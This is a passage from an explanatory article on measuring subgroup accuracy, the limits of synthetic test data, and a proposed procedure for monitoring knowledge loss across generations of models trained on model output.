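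Their experiments had mixed results. In a test on toxic online comments, developers could consider only one identity group when making their choices, but the researchers then measured accuracy on every group. When that one group was black people, one reweighting method lowered accuracy in the worst group from 48% to 38%, while average accuracy stayed at about 92%. However, the results varied by about 12 points between runs. Group DRO raised the worst group's accuracy to 67%. Robustness training can therefore help groups it does not target, but a developer should retest the whole reference set after using it.

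### Synthetic test cases and their circularity

When a group has too few real cases, a developer might generate more. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*, tried this with intensive-care records. They divided patients into 32 subgroups by age, sex and ethnicity, and measured a prediction model's performance on 80% of the real patients in each. They then estimated that result twice, from the remaining 20% and from a large set of synthetic patients. With their best generator, the synthetic estimate was closer to the 80% result in 72 to 84% of subgroups, depending on the hospital dataset and the task.

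A later study by the same researchers, *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026), used chest scans of people with and without Covid-19. Tests on synthetic scans ranked seven subgroups in the same order as a large real test, while a small real test matched that order much less closely (a rank correlation of 0.61, where 1 is perfect). For subgroups with fewer than 1,500 real scans in the small test, the synthetic estimates had less than half the error of the small test's estimates, but for larger subgroups they had about two and a half times as much.

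In both studies, the generator had been trained on much of the data used as ground truth. All the intensive-care records came from its training set, as did 72% of the scans in the pool from which the researchers drew the real tests. The results show that a generator can reproduce differences in its training data, but not that it can predict how a model would perform on new patients from a small group. The generated scans also matched the requested age only loosely. A separate classifier assigned them to the correct age group, out of five, 33 to 37% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

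Generating more cases doesn't add information about a group. Ten thousand synthetic patients based on 30 real ones make the margin of error look tiny, but they contain only what the generator learned from those 30 and from other groups. According to the 2025 study, generators also tend to smooth out rare patterns in their training data. Kutzner and colleagues describe a similar problem with simulated survey respondents, whose average answers can match those of real people even though they give too few extreme answers.

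In recursive training, a test written by a model from the lineage can miss the loss entirely. If the lineage has lost injera, the questions labelled "injera" may describe pancakes, and the next model may answer them all correctly. A generator trained only on the original data and kept outside the lineage would avoid this failure, but it would still need a check against whatever real cases exist.

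### A procedure for monitoring a lineage

These measurements can be combined into a five-step procedure. Researchers have tested parts of it separately, but the full sequence is a proposal.

1. **Archive original data.** Before the first generation, the developer stores a random sample of human data and never trains on it. To have a 95% chance of including an item with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, the archive needs about 30,000 documents. This is the best-tested step, since geneticists have used old specimens to identify lost alleles, and several experiments with models have used fixed sets of human data.

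2. **Stratify the reference set.** The developer adds enough questions for each important group, about 150 if the models' results have a correlation of 0.5 and a 10-point fall is the smallest that matters. With 20 groups, the stricter threshold raises this to about 280 each. The statistics are well established, and when Kotawala checked the paired formula on three pairs of real models, it gave close to the intended 80% chance of detection. A separate part of the archive should remain unlabelled for slice discovery, with another part held back to confirm what the search finds.

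3. **Plant marker items.** The developer adds harmless invented facts to the first training set, some with one copy and others with 10, 100 or 1,000. If every generation has the same sample size and copies frequencies exactly, drift should remove 84% of the single-copy markers and 18% of the ten-copy markers within ten generations, but practically none with 100 copies. If many of those vanish too, drift is not the main cause. Writing some markers in a minority dialect could also reveal a filter that disfavours it. This step is a proposal. It has indirect support from Gilestro's simulations, in which every item's frequency was known, and from the data-poisoning research in which about 250 documents taught models a rare behaviour. A network may never learn a marker with only a few copies, so the developer must first check which ones the first model knows.

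4. **Run replicate lineages.** Several lineages with the same starting model and data but different random seeds help to separate drift from systematic losses. Gilestro ran 100 lineages in simulation, and Benati and colleagues ran 100 with a small network. Repeating the full training of a large model would be very expensive, so a developer would probably use smaller models with the same filters and settings. Whether their losses predict those of the large model would need testing.

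5. **Compare every generation with the first.** For each group, the developer records accuracy, log loss, the archived items that the model still produces, and diversity indices of several orders, with the same prompts and temperature each time. Comparing each model only with its parent can miss a slow decline. A fall from 80% to 79% would take about 25,600 questions per model to detect without pairing, but after ten such falls, 290 would be enough. Kübler and colleagues tested question-by-question comparison on compressed models, and its use over many generations of a language model is an extension of their work.
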